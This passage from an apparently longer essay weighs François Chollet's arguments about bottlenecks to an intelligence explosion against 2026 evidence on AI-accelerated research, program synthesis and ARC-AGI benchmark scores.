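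OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows where some of those bottlenecks are. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for serving models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If a project needs both kinds of work, people still have to write most of the serving code, which soon takes up most of the time. Some researchers were also using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. This fits the pattern of rapidly growing resource use that Chollet describes, although the success rate also doubled in seven months.

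Output figures can easily mislead. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main measurement, which is that scores on a combined benchmark index grew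 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

That would mean AI alone had added roughly four-fifths of the old rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's statement that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

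The estimate is shaky. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which suit AI better than messy research does. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for Chollet's argument.

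Even an accurate figure of 2 would not show whether $r$ is above 1, because capable assistants speed up a company's research at any value of $r$, and the pace may then level off as the easier improvements run out. A better test, based on the table, is whether the time per doubling keeps falling after spending on computing power stops rising. It should if $r$ is high enough to overcome the shortage of chips. Spending is still rising, so nobody has observed the loop running on its own.

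## Deep learning combined with program synthesis

Chollet also sees a limit in deep learning, the main technique of modern AI, which trains large neural networks on examples. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he argued that these networks cope badly with anything unlike their examples. He expected future AI to combine them with program synthesis, which is automatic search for a short program that fits given examples or a specification. If he was right about deep learning, a self-improving AI built on it would run short of examples whenever it researched something new.

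### Dense examples and the sorting problem

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using a long formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm changes these numbers to reduce the network's error on one example after another. Chollet describes the result as a continuous mapping from inputs to outputs. The mapping gives sensible answers between examples that lie close together, but training does not constrain its answers far from any example.

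He concludes that a network needs a "dense sampling" of the situations it will face, which could mean anything from 10,000 examples to "trillions and trillions". The range is so wide because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of independent features in the problem. If the network needs examples at ten values of each feature, covering every combination of four features takes $10^4$, or 10,000, examples, while twelve features take a trillion. Real problems usually need fewer because their features tend to vary together.

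Chollet's clearest example is sorting. A network learns to sort from jumbled lists paired with their sorted versions. Ten different numbers can appear in 3,628,800 orders and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion, so the training examples can include only a tiny share of the possible orders. A few lines of code with two nested loops can sort any list. The inner loop walks along the list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, and the outer loop repeats the walk. Starting from 3, 1, 2, the first walk swaps 3 with 1 and then 3 with 2, which gives 1, 2, 3. The same code can sort a thousand numbers because it applies a general rule and doesn't rely on stored lists.

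Chollet told Fridman there were "no hard limitations" on what a deep network can learn, given a flexible enough network and enough examples, but he objected that learning this way is extremely inefficient. Even so, he underestimated how far deep learning would go. He thought it would be "very, very challenging" for deep learning to keep up an enjoyable 20-minute conversation, though he didn't rule it out, and chatbots now do this routinely. They can also get around the sorting problem by writing the two loops and running them.

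### Searching for programs

In 2019, the only practical use of program synthesis Chollet knew of was Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. If a column of dates starts with 2019-09-14 and a user types 14/09/2019 beside it, Flash Fill looks for a short program that turns the first into the second, then runs it on the rest of the column. If the first date were 2019-05-05, the example would not show whether the day or the month comes first, but a second example could settle it. A few examples are often enough because few short programs fit them all.

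Longer programs are much harder to find. With 100 building blocks available at each step, there are $100^6$, or a trillion, possible six-step programs. Chollet had hopes for genetic programming, which makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps those that work best. But he said that nobody had found the "engine" of program synthesis. He first compared the field to deep learning in the 1990s, then called that too optimistic because researchers already had backpropagation by that time, the procedure for working out how to adjust each number in a network. He agreed with Fridman that program synthesis was in "the winter before backprop".

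In Chollet's later design, deep learning narrows the search for a program. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a network that suggests promising candidates, a symbolic search that assembles building blocks into a program for the problem at hand, and a library that stores useful new pieces. If the network cuts 100 choices to five at each of six steps, only 15,625 programs remain, but the search succeeds only if the right block is among the five every time. If the chance of that is 90 percent at each step, the right program remains among the candidates in 53 percent of cases, and the figure would presumably be lower for problems unlike any the network has seen. The hybrid therefore needs fewer examples than a network alone, but the network's guesses still depend on the examples it has seen.

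### The bitter lesson

Fridman asked Chollet about "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power are the most effective in the end. Chollet agreed about the past, since an algorithm that makes good use of computation keeps improving as long as computers do. He doubted the lesson would hold for the next 70 years. With unlimited computation, he said, "data is the bottleneck", and he thought AI was already reaching that stage.

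Here Chollet applies his general argument about bottlenecks to AI research, which he hardly does elsewhere in the interview. A machine that redesigns itself may use its chips far more efficiently, but it can't calculate the results of experiments that nobody has run.

The argument's weakness is that computation can produce some kinds of data, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. A system that writes code or proofs can check them automatically and learn from those that work. Much of AI research consists of writing code and measuring how well it performs, so a shortage of data may be least severe in the field where an explosion would have to start. Chollet's remedy, program synthesis, also weakens his conclusion, because if it lets machines learn from a handful of examples, a shortage of data would hold them back less than he expected.

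### A test of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into "generalizable programs". Experience covers only a small part of what could happen, and these programs let the system handle more of it. If two agents have the same priors and the same experience, the more intelligent one produces programs that work in more new situations. Skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase skill by adding training data or building knowledge of the task into the system.

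He told Fridman that he was working on a test based on this definition as "a fun side project", and published it two months later in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (November 2019). In the test, now called ARC-AGI, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "every shape slides down until it hits something", and then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this "few-shot generalization on novel tasks".

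The tasks assume only the priors that people are born with, so that the comparison with people is fair. Chollet thinks this knowledge is limited enough to write down. Evolution encodes knowledge in DNA very slowly, so only facts that stay true for something like millions of years can be included. He also wanted a test where practice would not raise the score, so each task has to be new to whoever takes the test.

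### How the scores rose

Making models bigger barely raised their scores on the first version of the test. The Decoder reports that even GPT-4.5 solved only about 10 percent of the tasks, while people consistently solve more than 95 percent. But in December 2024, a specialized version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, matched human performance. Chollet did not take this as proof of general intelligence. In a 2025 post on Willison's blog, he called the first version the simplest possible test of its kind and said that failing it meant "a near-total inability to adapt".

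The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released harder versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark in March 2025 and March 2026. ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to combine familiar ideas in new ways. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player must work out the goal. The foundation keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorize them.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Conditions |
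|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | Reasoning model |
| December 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Private tasks, $0.20 each |
| March 2026 | Leading models | ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% | At launch |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard setup |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Adapted setup |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | Standard setup |
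| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Adapted setup |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Private tasks, offline |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Open-source, offline |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), though The Decoder puts it at 1 to 2 percent. The foundation gave the launch scores in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the 2025 contest result in ARC Prize's review of the year, and the September scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the GPT-6.2 scores and the contest results that the foundation released on 4 December.

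The first version of the test went unbeaten for about five years, and the third for a little over five months, at least in the adapted setup, which differs from the standard one mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses two settings, one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and one that condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much these settings matter. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

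In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects setups that developers build for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer. The foundation still uses the standard setup to compare companies, and the choice of setup can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2 percent, according to Faisal, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8 percent there and 97.5 percent with an adapter.

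GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. That is a kind of efficiency, but Chollet's definition covers all of a system's experience, including training, and Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read. By that standard, a small model with 76 million parameters may be a more impressive learner. Faisal says it scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after its makers trained it from scratch.

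### Is this the hybrid he predicted?

Whether o3 does what Chollet recommended depends on what counts as a program. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes him as saying that o3 uses a neural network to guide a search through a space of programs, much as he had recommended. But o3's programs are instructions in ordinary language, and he had meant executable code. A computer can check code by running it on the example grids, but a model has to judge whether instructions in words work.

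Some later systems are closer to what Chollet had in mind. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Playing the game tests these rules, because the model can make a move and see whether the result fits. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 contest's paper prize for giving a model a full record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

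There is also direct evidence that the two methods complement each other. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system that uses no neural network and finds programs by evolutionary search, the approach Chollet had favored in 2019. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. Combined with the neural system that won the contest in 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the leaderboard. The neural system alone had won with 24.03 percent, although on a different set of tasks.

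The case for plain deep learning is that a neural network produced Astra's symbols. ARC Prize's account mentions no separate symbolic engine, and the adapted setup adds only memory. If general training and a lot of computation taught the model to write rules when it needs them, Sutton's lesson has held up better than Chollet expected. That outcome would also have surprised most experts. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 survey of 475 experts, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

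The best contest entry could be evidence for either view. Yi-Chia Chen's winning program ran offline on hidden tasks (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), so it could not query a large commercial model. Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each new task, but does not explain how much each contributes to Chen's program. Since the code is public, other researchers can remove parts of it and measure how far the score falls.

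Chollet seems to have been right that systems generalize better when they form explicit rules, but there is much less support for his view that program search has to be a separate component. The lack of support weakens the case against an intelligence explosion, because if AI had needed a component that nobody had found, self-improvement would have been delayed until someone found it.

### Ndea and the 2030 question

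By 2025, Chollet had already narrowed his criticism of deep learning. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This claim is about the first and broadest stage of a model's training, so it does not rule out generalization by models that go on to reason or adapt.

That year Chollet and Mike Knoop, his ARC Prize co-founder, started Ndea, a laboratory that gives program synthesis and deep learning equal importance. He discussed the laboratory in March 2026 in Lightcone's interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. The topics included replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs, although in 2019 he had said that deep learning would stay. According to an automated summary of the interview by Summify, he thinks general AI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a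 large store of knowledge.

The Lightcone interview also discussed the possibility of general AI by 2030. In 2019, eleven years before that date, Chollet had told Fridman that there was no truth to what startups told investors about AI arriving "within 15 years or even 10 years".

According to Summify, Ndea's approach prioritizes recursive self-improvement and aims to take people out of the loop. Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia* quotes the laboratory's goal of AI that keeps improving with "no bottlenecks in sight". In 2019 Chollet had denied only that self-improvement typically leads to an explosion, so these goals do not necessarily contradict his earlier view. Neither Summify's summary nor Lightcone's episode description includes a forecast of how fast Ndea's system would improve.

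A system with the growing library in Chollet's design can improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion. If the library doubles from 100 blocks to 200, there are 64 times as many six-step programs to search. But if the new blocks are so useful that three steps now do the work of six, the search shrinks from a trillion programs to eight million. Progress speeds up only if new blocks shorten programs enough to make up for the extra choices, and the system may find the most useful blocks first.

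His definition of intelligence gives him another way to hold both views. A learner cannot extract more from its experience than the experience contains, so a self-improving learner would approach the upper bound of his "conversion ratio" in ever smaller steps. But a bound on efficiency doesn't limit what machines can do, since even a perfectly efficient learner could gain more experience or run in more copies. To rule out an explosion in ability, Chollet would still have to argue that chips, experiments or data will run short, which is hard to reconcile with "no bottlenecks in sight".
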